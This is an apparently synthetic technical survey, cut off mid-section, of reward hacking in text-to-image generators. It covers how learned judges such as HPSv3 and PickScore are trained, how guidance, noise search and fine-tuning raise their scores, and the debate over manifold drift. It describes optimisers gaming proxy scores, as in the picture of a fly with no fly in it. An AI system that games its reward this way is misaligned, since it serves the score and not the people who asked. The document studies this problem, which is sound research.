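# Reward hacking with natural-looking images: what realism constraints leave unsolved in image generation

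## How image generators are optimised against learned judges

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into an image. Developers first train it to imitate a large collection of captioned images. Many then adjust it further, or steer it while it runs, to raise the scores its images receive from a second program, called a reward model or judge. The judge is a learned function that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a score meant to predict how much people would approve of the image. Judges score images faster than people can, so developers use them to train generators, choose among their outputs and compare generators. However, an image's score can rise without the image getting better.

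In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open generator from 2022, with "generate an image of a fly" and searched for pictures with a high Aesthetic Score, a measure of visual appeal learned from human ratings. The search found a striking, high-scoring picture with no fly in it. A more cautious search of their own design kept the fly and ended with a lower score. Over 45 animal prompts, the first search raised the mean Aesthetic Score from 5.37, for plain Stable Diffusion output, to 9.04, on a scale whose human ratings run from 1 to 10. Yet when GPT-4o compared the optimised pictures with the plain ones, it chose the optimised picture for only 19 of the 45 prompts (42.22%). This sample is too small to show that the pictures had become worse, and GPT-4o's instructions were to mark down overly vibrant colours. Still, a gain of more than three and a half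 points should have led GPT-4o to choose the optimised pictures more often than the plain ones.

### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, set out the flow version compactly. In training, the program takes a real image in compressed form, the latent z(0), and mixes it with random noise ε:

z(t) = (1 − t) · z(0) + t · ε

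At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt c, and learns to output the direction that leads from image to noise, v = ε − z(0). To make a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise at t = 1 and walks the other way in small steps, from t to a slightly smaller t′:

z(t′) = z(t) + (t′ − t) · v

A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. Diffusion models use the same idea. The network learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to images, and the usual samplers add a little fresh randomness at each reverse step (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*).

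At any point in the run, the program can estimate the final image by subtracting all the remaining noise in one step. This gives the clean estimate, ẑ(0) = z(t) − t · v, which would match the original image if v were exactly right. But many images could fit the same noisy input, so the estimate is close to an average of them. It is blurry early in the run and sharpens as t falls. Reward guidance, the first of the four methods below, scores this estimate.

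### Training a judge from choices

Most judges learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two pictures they like better than to put a number on one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A, c) is the judge's score for image A under prompt c, the model sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A, c) − r(B, c)]))

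Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If images A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being picked. If A leads by 1, about 73% of people should pick it, and if it leads by 3, about 95% should. Only the difference enters the formula, so the score has no natural zero. Judges also report their scores in different units. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) lists scores for a single generated face of 0.79 from ImageReward, 20.52 from PickScore and 0.30 from HPSv2.1. A gain of half a point may therefore be large on one judge and trivial on another. The formula also gives each image a single score for everybody, so when two raters want different things from a picture, the model treats their disagreement as chance.

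The choices come from different settings. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collected them through a web app in which a user writes a prompt, receives two images and picks one, after which a new image replaces the rejected one. Mannering and colleagues compared the instructions that raters received. Pick-a-Pic told users to click the image they personally preferred. The Human Preference Dataset, from which the HPS judges learned, asked raters to rank four images and mentioned aesthetic appeal, fit to the prompt and image quality together. ImageReward's raters ranked by fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that image quality took precedence over fit to the prompt in the second version of the Human Preference Dataset, so the training data for that judge already tended to favour prettier pictures over more faithful ones.

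Seven judges, or kinds of judge, recur in the research. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) groups them mainly by the type of model they are built on. Many are built on CLIP or BLIP, networks that learned to match images with captions. Newer ones are built on vision-language models, which are chatbots that accept pictures. Several of the training details come from *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) and *Human Preference Score v2* (2023).

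| Judge | Takes the prompt as input? | Built on | Learned from | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION Aesthetics (the Aesthetic Score) | No | A linear model on CLIP features | 176,000 human ratings of images | Black and colleagues |
| CLIP score | Yes | CLIP itself | Matching images with captions; no preference data | Mannering and colleagues |
| ImageReward | Yes | BLIP | Human ratings and rankings of generated images | Abdel Magid and colleagues |
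| PickScore | Yes | CLIP | About 500,000 choices from Pick-a-Pic | Ban and colleagues |
| HPSv2, HPSv2.1 | Yes | CLIP | For v2, preferences over images from nine generators and the COCO photo collection | *Human Preference Score v2* |
| HPSv3 | Yes | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model | About 1 million pairs, judged on appeal and on fit to the prompt | Ban and colleagues |
| Vision-language model as scorer | Usually, as a question about the image | A general-purpose model | Often no preference data at all | Abdel Magid and colleagues |

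The last row covers several designs. VQAScore is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Black and colleagues had a model called LLaVA describe the image without seeing the prompt, then measured how closely the description matched the prompt. Ban and colleagues break the prompt into yes/no questions and score the share of yes answers. If an object such as a red hat is missing, every further question about it counts as a no. On 1,810 of the yes/no questions, the vision-language model they chose for training agreed with a human annotator 91.9% of the time.

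Developers are also building much larger judges of the Bradley–Terry type. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one trained on about 5 million votes over the outputs of more than 100 generators. The developers randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images to make the score less sensitive to such surface properties. They say the score does not explicitly check whether an image follows its prompt, even though the prompt is one of its two inputs.

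The judge in that example never received the word "fly", which may explain why the fly is missing. But Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show the same thing happening with HPSv3, which does receive the prompt. They made one picture from an ordinary caption and another from a rewritten prompt that asked for poor lighting, little background detail and a noisy, low-quality look. They then scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt. The picture that followed that prompt scored 0.17, while the clean, attractive picture made from the ordinary caption scored 11.56. The gaps are smaller in the two other pairs they print (2.67 and 3.93), but HPSv3 scored the wrong picture higher in all three.

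HPSv3 is a reasonable judge by the usual measure. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that the model picks the image people preferred in 72.8% to 85.4% of pairs, depending on the test set, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the remaining errors must reflect disagreement among raters. When whole generators are ranked by their average score, the model's ranking correlates with the human ranking at 0.94. Errors on single images can cancel out in those averages, but optimisation works on single images and favours whichever score highest, even if the score is a mistake.

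### Four ways to raise the score

Reward guidance acts during the sampling run and leaves the generator's weights alone. At each step the program computes the clean estimate, decodes it into an image and passes that image to the judge. It then backpropagates: it works backwards through the judge, the decoder and the generator to find how each number in the current noisy latent would have to change for the score to rise. The result is a gradient g, and the ordinary step gains one extra term:

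g = gradient of R(D(ẑ(0)), c) with respect to z(t)

z(t′) = z(t) + (t′ − t) · v + λ · g

Here R is the judge, D the decoder and λ the strength of the push. When λ is zero, this is plain sampling. The method needs a judge with usable gradients, and it takes a lot of computation because every step requires a backward pass through the whole generator. Jeon and Kim designed their own variant mainly to reduce that computation. In the early steps, the judge also has to score blurry images, although its raters compared finished pictures.

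A second method leaves the sampling rule as it is and searches for better starting noise. The program generates a complete image, scores it, computes how the noise should change, and tries again. Abdel Magid and colleagues write the update used by ReNO, one popular version, as

ε ← ε + η · gradient of [K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, c), c)]

where G is the entire generator, η the step size and K a regularising term that restrains the search. The flyless picture came from a method of this family, direct noise optimisation, which also adjusts the noise that the sampler injects later in the run. Zhai and colleagues gave it 50 rounds per picture. That took about five minutes, against two or three seconds for an ordinary sample.

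Best-of-n selection, a much cruder method, draws n images from the unchanged generator and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no gradients, so it works with any judge, but its effect is strictly limited. If a kind of picture turns up with probability p in a single draw, it turns up among n draws with probability at most n times p, so choosing the best of 50 can make it at most 50 times as common. In the animal test, the best of 50 had a mean Aesthetic Score of 6.11, compared with 9.04 for noise optimisation, and GPT-4o preferred it to a plain sample in 55.55% of comparisons. Going from 30 draws to 50 added only 0.07 to the score. Gradient methods can reach pictures that the generator would practically never produce by chance, which makes them attractive but probably also dangerous.

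The remaining method, fine-tuning, changes the generator's weights, so that every later picture carries the effect. A common form of the objective is

maximise: average of r(x, c) − β · KL(tuned generator ‖ reference generator)

The reference generator is the pretrained model before any optimisation against a judge. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Some developers leave the penalty out. Black and colleagues treat each denoising step as a decision and the final score as the reward for the whole sequence. They adjust the weights to make the steps behind high-scoring pictures more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and it works even when the score has no gradient, as with file size. A widely used successor, group relative policy optimisation, generates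 several pictures for each prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

Developers can also fine-tune a generator on pairs of preferred and rejected images without training a separate judge. The usual technique, direct preference optimisation, replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the ratio between an image's probability under the tuned generator and its probability under the reference model.

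Fine-tuning can make a generator follow its prompts much less closely. When Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps on HPSv3 alone, its score on the yes/no checklist fell by roughly 14%. Its HPSv3 score rose by 33%, though that percentage means little because the scale has no true zero.

### What counts as reward hacking

The proxy score is the number the judge returns, and the true value is what the designer or user wanted that number to measure. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score while the true value stays level or falls. Hong and colleagues define it slightly more narrowly, requiring performance on the true objective to get worse. The broader definition suits the animal pictures better, since the evidence there shows a large gain in score and no detectable gain in anything else.

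Nobody can measure the true value directly, so researchers use substitutes such as human votes, comparisons by a vision-language model, or a held-out judge, meaning a scorer that wasn't used in the optimisation. In the animal test, CLIP score can serve as the held-out judge. The pictures with the Aesthetic Score of 9.04 had an average CLIP score of 22.96, while those from the more cautious search had a lower Aesthetic Score, 5.65, but a higher average CLIP score, 25.96. However, each substitute can share the original judge's faults. CLIP may do so here, because the Aesthetic Score is itself built on it. The definition also doesn't specify whose wishes determine the true value. A user who asks for a murky photograph and a company that wants its product to look good may judge the same output in opposite ways.

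### Three meanings of "realistic"

A 512 by 512 colour image is a list of 786,432 numbers, and choosing those numbers at random produces static. Natural-looking images occupy a thin region, called the image manifold, in the space of all possible images. No one has a formula for this region, so in practice researchers approximate it by the images a pretrained generator can produce. An off-manifold exploit raises the judge's score through changes that no natural image shows, such as a faint pattern of adversarial noise. An on-manifold exploit raises the score with an image that looks natural but is no better, for example one with needlessly vivid colours.

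"What a pretrained generator can produce" can mean at least three things, and it matters a good deal which one a safeguard enforces.

- **Possible under the reference generator.** Some prompt and some starting noise lead the generator to this picture. The test is weak. Everything that noise optimisation finds will pass it, because the weights have not changed.
- **Probable under the reference generator.** Across the prompts people ordinarily write, the generator often makes pictures like this one. A glossy portrait passes easily. A picture that depends on a very unusual draw of noise does not.
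- **Probable given this prompt.** Among the pictures the generator makes for this particular request, such a picture is common.

The clean picture from Guo and colleagues that scored 11.56 was an ordinary output from an ordinary caption, so the generator could obviously produce it and probably produces many like it. But it should be rare as an answer to a prompt for a dim and noisy picture. An attractive image that ignores the prompt can therefore be realistic in the first sense, and usually in the second, while failing in the third. The KL penalty above, when computed prompt by prompt, measures departure in the third sense, but a large enough gain in score will outweigh it. The penalty also depends on the reference generator. If that model already makes pictures prettier than the prompt calls for, the pretty picture is probable given the prompt, and the penalty won't discourage it.

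Researchers disagree about why the score can rise without the picture improving. Zhai and colleagues hold that optimisation pushes the generator towards images unlike those the judge learned from, where its scores are no longer reliable. A second view is that judges also make errors on natural images, and that different judges make different errors. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), which studies the filling-in of missing image regions, found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, vivid pictures and PickScore to dim, muted ones. Guo and colleagues argue that the judge works as designed, and that the mistake is applying the average taste of its raters to every user.

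## First view: reward hacking comes from leaving the range of natural images

Zhai and colleagues trace reward hacking to images unlike those the judge was trained on, for which its training doesn't determine the right score. An optimiser that produces such images can raise the score without improving the picture. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, call drift toward such images a root cause of reward hacking. Much of the supporting work is older, though, and deals with image classifiers rather than judges.

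### Why a judge's gradient points to noise

Suppose an image consisted of only two numbers, a and b, and b was zero in every natural image. A judge that returns a and a judge that returns a + 100b would then give identical scores to any given natural image. No set of human choices between natural images could distinguish between the two judges, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the scores of the two images in each pair. But the score a has the gradient (1, 0), which runs along the natural images, while a + 100b has the gradient (1, 100). An optimiser that follows the second gradient changes b a hundred times as fast as a, so the score rises sharply and the image leaves the natural range almost at once.

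A 512 by 512 image has 786,432 colour values, and most directions are like b. Small effects also add up. If changing one colour value by an amount too faint to see raises the score by a hundred-thousandth of a point, then a similar change to every value, each in whichever direction helps, raises it by nearly eight points. A viewer would notice at most a little grain.

Classifier researchers call this kind of deliberate change an adversarial attack. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, found the same weakness in classifier guidance, a forerunner of reward guidance. Classifier guidance uses a classifier's gradient to push the picture towards a label such as "hen". The paper repeats a 2020 proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without changing its training loss or accuracy. A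 developer therefore can't judge the gradient from the classifier's accuracy. Preference training has the same gap, because it trains the judge to rank pairs of pictures correctly but doesn't constrain how the score slopes around each picture.

Kawar and colleagues also relay a concern about measuring realism. The usual measure, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares generated images with real ones using the internal features of a classifier called Inception (a lower value is better). A sampler that follows one classifier's gradient may fool Inception as well, which would improve FID without improving the pictures.

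### Gradients that look like image content

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier resist such attacks. The program alters each training image along the gradient to make the classifier fail, then trains the classifier to give the altered image its correct label. In the two-number example, this reduces the factor of 100, because an attacker would exploit b first. The gradient then points mostly along a, the direction in which natural images differ.

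Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give the general version of this argument. If moving an image off the manifold changes a model's output less than moving it along the manifold, the model's gradients must lie roughly along the manifold. That would explain an earlier finding that the gradients of hardened classifiers look like parts of objects, while those of ordinary classifiers look like static. Srinivas and Bordt confirmed the pattern in models hardened by adversarial training, by averaging over random noise, and by penalizing the size of the gradient. They also found that hardening can make a model too robust.

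A classifier used for guidance has to work on half-finished pictures, so Kawar and colleagues added random noise to each training image before attacking it. They stopped each attack as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer, because a full attack on an already noisy picture could overwhelm the classifier early in training. When they changed given pictures to raise the probability of a chosen label, the gradient of the classifier trained this way produced less adversarial noise and more of the requested object than an ordinary classifier's did.

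The effect on whole generated pictures was smaller. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, FID was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with an ordinary classifier and 2.85 with the hardened one. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose from 0.70 to 0.78 to 0.82. Recall, roughly the share of the real images' variety that the generator covers, fell from 0.65 to 0.59 to 0.56. Human raters preferred the pictures made with the hardened classifier. But the ordinary classifier had already brought most of the gain in FID, so its gradient can't have been all noise. "Hen" is also an easy target, because nearly every visible change that makes a picture more hen-like is a legitimate improvement. A hardened model that scores beauty would also have a gradient made of visible content, but that content could be extra colour that nobody asked for.

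### Keeping each update near the manifold

A sampler can also leave the judge alone and change where it applies the gradient. In 2023 He, Murata and colleagues proposed a method called manifold-preserving guided diffusion. As *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) describes it, the method differentiates the score with respect to the predicted clean image, where ordinary reward guidance differentiates with respect to the noisy latent. In the notation used above for reward guidance, the correction is

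ẑ(0) ← ẑ(0) + λ · gradient of R(D(ẑ(0)), c) with respect to ẑ(0)

and the sampler takes its next step from the corrected estimate. The program no longer has to work backwards through the generator, which saves computation. One variant adds an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. Whatever comes out must be something the rebuilding network can produce, and faint pixel noise mostly doesn't survive the compression. Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, describe the effect as restricting the update to the autoencoder's image manifold.

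That manifold is wide. Stable Diffusion and related models already pass every image through an autoencoder's decoder, so every reward-hacked image they have produced lies within that autoencoder's range.

Tighter methods estimate the local shape of the manifold and project the gradient onto it. For a small update, this removes the normal part, which points directly away from the manifold, and keeps the tangential part, which runs along it. *Diffusion State-Guided Projected Gradient for Inverse Problems* (2024) proves that, for a small enough step, the projected update ends closer to the manifold than the unprojected one. The proof doesn't limit how far from the manifold either update can end, and it may not cover strong guidance, which takes large steps.

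The benefit can be large in practice. *Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling* (2026) tests it in image restoration, where a program reconstructs a photograph from a damaged copy. The paper compares its sampler with and without the step that repeatedly projects the estimate back onto the manifold, using 100 faces and 100 ImageNet pictures at three levels of noise. Projection improved all three quality measures in all 24 settings. On average, it brought the result 2.47 decibels closer to the original and cut a measure of perceptual difference by 38%. But restoration is a favourable case, because the damaged copy is real evidence about the original. Many pictures fit that evidence, and projection helps the sampler choose one that looks like a photograph. Reward guidance uses a learned model's score in place of that evidence.

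*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) gives what may be the best recent evidence that guidance does leave the manifold and that evaluators miss it. A generator's network may output the noise ε, the direction v, or the clean image itself. Guidance needs the clean image, so if the network outputs ε or v, the clean image has to be calculated from it, which rescales the network's errors. With t = 1 as pure noise, an error in v is multiplied by t, which is harmless because t is at most 1, but an error in ε is multiplied by t/(1 − t), which is 99 at t = 0.99. Errors in ε are therefore magnified most when the sample is almost all noise, which is also when the generator's own pull towards natural images is weakest.

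To isolate the effect, Lee and Lee trained three small networks that differed only in what they predicted. The data were points near two crossed lines in a 512-dimensional space. Under strong guidance from a classifier, 93.3% of samples stayed close to the lines when the network predicted the clean image, compared with 21.5% when it predicted the direction and 0.5% when it predicted noise.

They then steered full-sized image generators towards 143 species of bird, using one classifier for guidance and another for evaluation. At the same evaluation accuracy, about 26.6%, a generator that predicts clean images produced pictures closer to real photographs of those species than one that predicts noise (an FID of 32.9 against 38.1). The generators also differ in architecture, so the bird result is less conclusive than the crossed lines, but it does show that a classifier can recognise the target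 species equally often in two sets of pictures that differ in realism. Of 17 recent papers on such guidance that Lee and Lee surveyed, 15 used no measure that would have revealed the difference.

### What Han and colleagues mean by drift

Han and colleagues extend this argument from guidance to fine-tuning. Let M be the set of images that the reference generator can produce from any noise it might draw. A fine-tuned generator shows manifold drift if it can produce images outside M.

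This definition corresponds to "possible under the reference generator", the weakest of the three senses of "realistic" given earlier. By that standard, the flyless picture never drifted, since it came from an unchanged generator, so drift can't be necessary for reward hacking. The definition is also hard to apply literally. An idealised flow model with a smooth network and Gaussian starting noise gives every region of its space some probability, so nothing lies outside M. A usable test has to limit how far a sample may be from the manifold, and Han and colleagues set such a limit in their toy experiment.

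Their theorem about drift is easiest to see on a curved surface in ordinary space. A sample sits on the surface, and one training step of size α shifts it by roughly α times some vector. If that vector has any component perpendicular to the surface, the sample leaves the surface for every sufficiently small α. In the proof, the step lifts the sample off the tangent plane by an amount proportional to α, but a smooth surface bends away from its tangent plane only in proportion to the square of the distance travelled, here about α². As α shrinks, α² shrinks much faster, so the surface can't bend enough to meet the sample.

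A nonzero normal part is sufficient for drift. Han and colleagues say they do not claim that every update has one, but the condition looks easy to meet, because the manifold is thin and nearly any imprecision in an update will point partly off it. The theorem holds for any training loss, including harmless ones, and covers displacements too small to see as well as ones that ruin the picture. It gives a mechanism by which samples can leave the manifold, but only experiments can show whether such departures explain the rise in a judge's score.

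### Why one training method drifts, and the proposed repair

The method under suspicion is FlowDPO, the version of direct preference optimisation for flow models. Exact image probabilities are too expensive to compute, so FlowDPO substitutes the network's prediction error. Take a preferred image w and a rejected image l. Let e(w) be the squared error the tuned network makes when it predicts the direction v for a noisy version of w, and let Δ(w) be that error minus the error of the reference generator. Define Δ(l) in the same way. The loss is

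FlowDPO loss = log(1 + exp(β · [Δ(w) − Δ(l)]))

Training can lower this loss by predicting the preferred image better or by predicting the rejected image worse. There are countless ways to be worse, and the formula doesn't specify where samples should go once they have moved away from the rejected image, so they may well go off the manifold. The strength of this effect depends heavily on β, because the loss flattens out once β times the bracket is strongly negative. With β = 100 this happens after a small change, while with β = 1 the pressure continues until the two errors are far apart.

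Han and colleagues add a third term, the anchor, and call the result ThermoDPO. The version they use in their main experiments, ThermoDPO-weighted, has the loss

τ · log(1 + exp([Δ(w) − Δ(l)] / τ) + exp((1 − t)² · e(w) / τ)), with τ = t/β

Apart from the scaling by τ, the first two terms are FlowDPO with 1/τ in place of β. The anchor grows when the network predicts the preferred image badly, so training can no longer succeed just by worsening its predictions for the rejected one. The factor (1 − t)² makes the anchor strongest near the clean end of the run, where the final details form, whereas an earlier version of the loss used t², which made the anchor vanish there. The parameter τ acts as a temperature. As it approaches zero, the loss approaches the largest of three numbers: zero, Δ(w) − Δ(l), and (1 − t)² · e(w). When the third is largest, the method amounts to further training on preferred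 images alone, known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

When the network estimates the clean version of a noised preferred image in one step, the squared distance from that estimate to the manifold is guaranteed not to exceed the loss for t up to one half. The preferred image lies on the manifold by assumption, so the estimate is at least as close to the manifold as it is to that image, and the anchor already penalizes the distance to the image. Han and colleagues point out that the bound holds for one image at a time and does not cover the distribution of images that the tuned generator will make from fresh noise.

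The anchor holds the generator close to whichever images the judge preferred. If the judge preferred a natural-looking picture for a bad reason, the anchor pulls the generator towards that picture.

### The toy surface

Han and colleagues first tested the idea on a curved strip in three-dimensional space, with two bumps and a dip between them. They labeled the bumps as preferred and the dip as rejected. They trained a small flow model to produce points on the strip, then tuned it with each method for another 10,000 steps. They drew 10,000 points from each tuned model and counted a point as on the manifold if its height was within 0.15 of the surface. The table shows some of the results.

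| Method | In the preferred region | On the manifold | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FlowDPO, β = 10 | 76.7% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% |
| FlowDPO with a KL-style penalty, β = 1 | 51.7% | 87.4% | 45.7% |
| FlowDPO plus training on preferred points, β = 1 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 82.9% |
| Training on preferred points only | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% |
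| ThermoDPO-weighted, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% |

At β = 1, FlowDPO put 92% of its points above or below the bumps and none on the surface, yet judged by its preference score alone, it would have looked successful. ThermoDPO-weighted reached practically the same score with 92.2% of its points on the surface.

The collapse was complete only on this strip. On four other shapes (a plane, a cylinder, a sphere and a saddle), FlowDPO at β = 1 kept between 28.1% and 62.6% of its points on the surface, while ThermoDPO-weighted kept at least 96%. The pairwise comparison may also contribute little to ThermoDPO's results. ThermoDPO's combined score, the average of the last two columns as a fraction, stayed between 0.888 and 0.899 as β ranged from 1 to 500. Plain training on preferred points, the simplest method, scored 0.858 after 10,000 steps and 0.954 after 100,000, which is higher than ThermoDPO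 scored after 10,000.

This experiment could not reveal a faulty preference, because Han and colleagues chose the preferred region themselves and counted reaching it as success. If the judge had scored one of the bumps highly but people had disliked it, ThermoDPO-weighted would have moved its points there just as efficiently, kept them on the surface, and received the same score.

The theoretical argument against drift has a similar limit. Han and colleagues start from the distribution that best satisfies the reward-minus-KL objective, in which an image's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference generator times exp(r/β). An image with zero probability under the reference generator also has zero probability in this distribution, so the ideal solution never drifts. But if β = 1 and the judge overrates a natural image by 3 points, the ideal solution makes that image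 about 20 times as common, relative to other images, as it would be with the correct score.

### Real images

In their main image test, Han and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with prompts that ask for written words, such as a signpost with a given text. They generated 64 images for each of 1,000 prompts and scored them by optical character recognition (OCR), in which a program reads the text in the image. They kept one preferred and one rejected image from each set of 64, and every method trained on pairs or preferred images from this collection.

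Three other scores served as held-out judges: GenEval, which checks for the requested objects, HPSv3, and another learned judge called UnifiedReward. The results also depend on the strength of classifier-free guidance, a standard sampling technique. The generator computes one direction with the prompt, v(c), and one without it, v(∅), and the sampler follows

v(∅) + ω · [v(c) − v(∅)]

so that any ω above 1 exaggerates the influence of the prompt. The table shows the scores at ω = 4.5, with β = 100 wherever a method uses it.

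| Training | OCR (the training score) | GenEval | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| FlowDPO with a KL-style penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| FlowDPO plus training on preferred pictures | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 | 3.10 |
| Training on preferred pictures only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

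FlowDPO raised the training score but lowered the other three, which is consistent with reward hacking. ThermoDPO-weighted raised all four. Results were similar with a second generator, FLUX.2-klein-base-4B. FlowDPO raised OCR from 0.55 to 0.83 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.07 to 7.88, while ThermoDPO-weighted raised them to 0.72 and 9.54.

ThermoDPO-weighted gains an average of 16.0% across the four scores, against 13.1% for training on preferred pictures only. That average includes OCR, the score every method was trying to raise. Training on preferred pictures only did better on each of the three held-out scores, with an average gain of about 9%, compared with 5.5% for ThermoDPO-weighted. (Both averages include percentage gains in the HPSv3 score, which mean little.) ThermoDPO's advantage is that it scores much higher on OCR while giving up only some of the gain elsewhere, which is a respectable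 result but more modest than the four-score average suggests.

The amount of damage also depends on the guidance setting. At ω = 2, the untrained generator scored 5.38 on HPSv3, FlowDPO 7.18 and ThermoDPO-weighted 7.29. FlowDPO also beat the untrained generator on UnifiedReward and scored lower only on GenEval (0.49 against 0.53). If its samples had left the manifold, two of the three held-out metrics did not detect it.

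None of these four scores measures distance from the manifold. Han and colleagues infer drift in real pictures from falling held-out scores and from what they see in the samples, and the two don't always match. For example, they report visible degradation in pictures from FlowDPO with the KL-style penalty, but the held-out scores for those pictures are almost the same as the untrained generator's. Perhaps those scores fail to reflect a real defect. That would support the claim that drift is easy to overlook, but weaken the held-out scores as evidence for anything else in the table.

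The human comparison doesn't add much evidence, because the only rater was one of the paper's authors, who had a stake in the outcome. The rater compared pictures for 30 prompts, judging text accuracy and visual quality separately, with ties allowed. ThermoDPO-weighted was competitive on text accuracy and was generally rated better on visual quality.

### Rewards that notice the whole picture

Han and colleagues recognize that OCR is a special kind of reward, which they call manifold-unaware because it depends only on whether the words are right. A generator can visibly ruin the background without lowering its score. They call PickScore manifold-aware because it responds to the quality of the whole image. They say drift can still happen under such a reward, but people will hardly notice it because the images still look good.

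The distinction is useful, and it limits what their experiments can show. They chose OCR training because hacking is easier to observe there, so they tested their explanation where it was most likely to hold. The claim is difficult to check for PickScore. If pictures look natural and the score still rises without real improvement, the pictures may have drifted imperceptibly out of the range of natural images, or they may be natural images that the judge overrates. The OCR experiments do not distinguish between these two possibilities. The next section considers the second explanation.

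The prediction that damage under PickScore will be hard to see isn't especially well supported either. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that training on PickScore tends to lower image quality, while training on OCR slightly worsens aesthetics. This suggests that PickScore, the supposedly manifold-aware reward, did more noticeable harm than OCR.

### What current guidance methods guarantee

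Several methods from 2026 extend the first view to oversaturated colour, which is harder to classify than adversarial noise. Esmati and colleagues and *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) both attribute the garish colours of strong classifier-free guidance to drift off the manifold. This kind of guidance uses no judge, so vivid colour in a generated picture does not by itself show that a judge rewarded it.

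Both groups split the guidance term into a part along the direction in which the model's probability density changes fastest and a part at right angles to it. Jia and colleagues penalize movement along that direction ten times as heavily as movement at right angles to it. Esmati and colleagues shrink the first part and also weaken the guidance towards the end of the run. They ask whether a picture is probable, rather than whether it is possible as Han and colleagues do, because they define drift as departure from the densities the model would normally pass through.

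On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Esmati and colleagues raised ω from 7 to 15. With ordinary guidance, their saturation measure rose from 0.515 to 0.644 and FID worsened from 35.61 to 52.65. With their method, saturation rose from 0.482 to 0.581 and FID worsened from 32.18 to 40.78. Colours with their method at ω = 15 were therefore still more saturated than with ordinary guidance at ω = 7. As Esmati and colleagues say, their method reduces the drift but does not eliminate it.

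If a judge fails on unfamiliar pictures, one can also update the judge to handle them instead of keeping the generator away from them. *DiffusionReward* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which deals with restoring damaged photographs of faces, describes the aim of preventing reward hacking as keeping the output on the manifold of real faces. Its safeguard is to keep updating the judge while the restoration network trains, so that the judge adapts to the pictures the network has begun to make.

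The strongest formal guarantee comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*. Ordinary guidance denoises the sample and then adds the gradient, which may push it off the manifold again. Zhang and colleagues reverse the order. They take the gradient step first and denoise afterwards, so that the denoiser acts as an approximate projection back onto the learned images. If x is the current sample, f the quantity to be minimised, η the step size and P the denoiser, the new sample is

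x′ = (1 − ε) · x + ε · P(x − η · gradient of f(x))

where ε is here a small fixed fraction and not noise. When the natural set is compact and convex, the denoiser's output differs from the exact projection by at most a constant times the noise level, so the error fades as the run proceeds. For a strongly convex f, meaning one shaped like a bowl, the samples approach the best point in the set. For less regular objectives, or on a curved manifold, they approach a point where no small move along the set improves f to first order. The proofs assume a perfect denoiser and training data that represent the natural set faithfully, and the experiments deal with synthetic problems, motion planning and reinforcement learning rather than judges of images.

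Suppose all the assumptions held for an image generator, and let f be the judge's score with its sign reversed. The sampler would then settle on a natural image whose score no small natural change could raise. Lee and Lee call a failure graceful when guidance misses its target but the image stays realistic, so they would call this outcome graceful even if the picture were wrong. If the judge gave its highest score to a realistic picture without a fly, a better optimiser would more reliably produce such a picture for a user who had asked for a fly.

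## Second view: the judge's errors remain among natural images

On the second view, reward hacking happens when a sampler selects among natural images by the judge's score. Judges make errors on natural images as well as strange ones, so a search limited to natural images will still tend to end at the ones the judge overrates. The first view can also be true, since a single judge can make both kinds of error.

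### Two parts of the error

Fix a prompt, and write the judge's score R for an image x as the true value V plus an error E:

R(x) = V(x) + E(x)

At any point on the manifold, the gradient of E has a normal part, which projection removes, and a tangential part, which it keeps. The optimiser then follows

tangential part of ∇V + tangential part of ∇E

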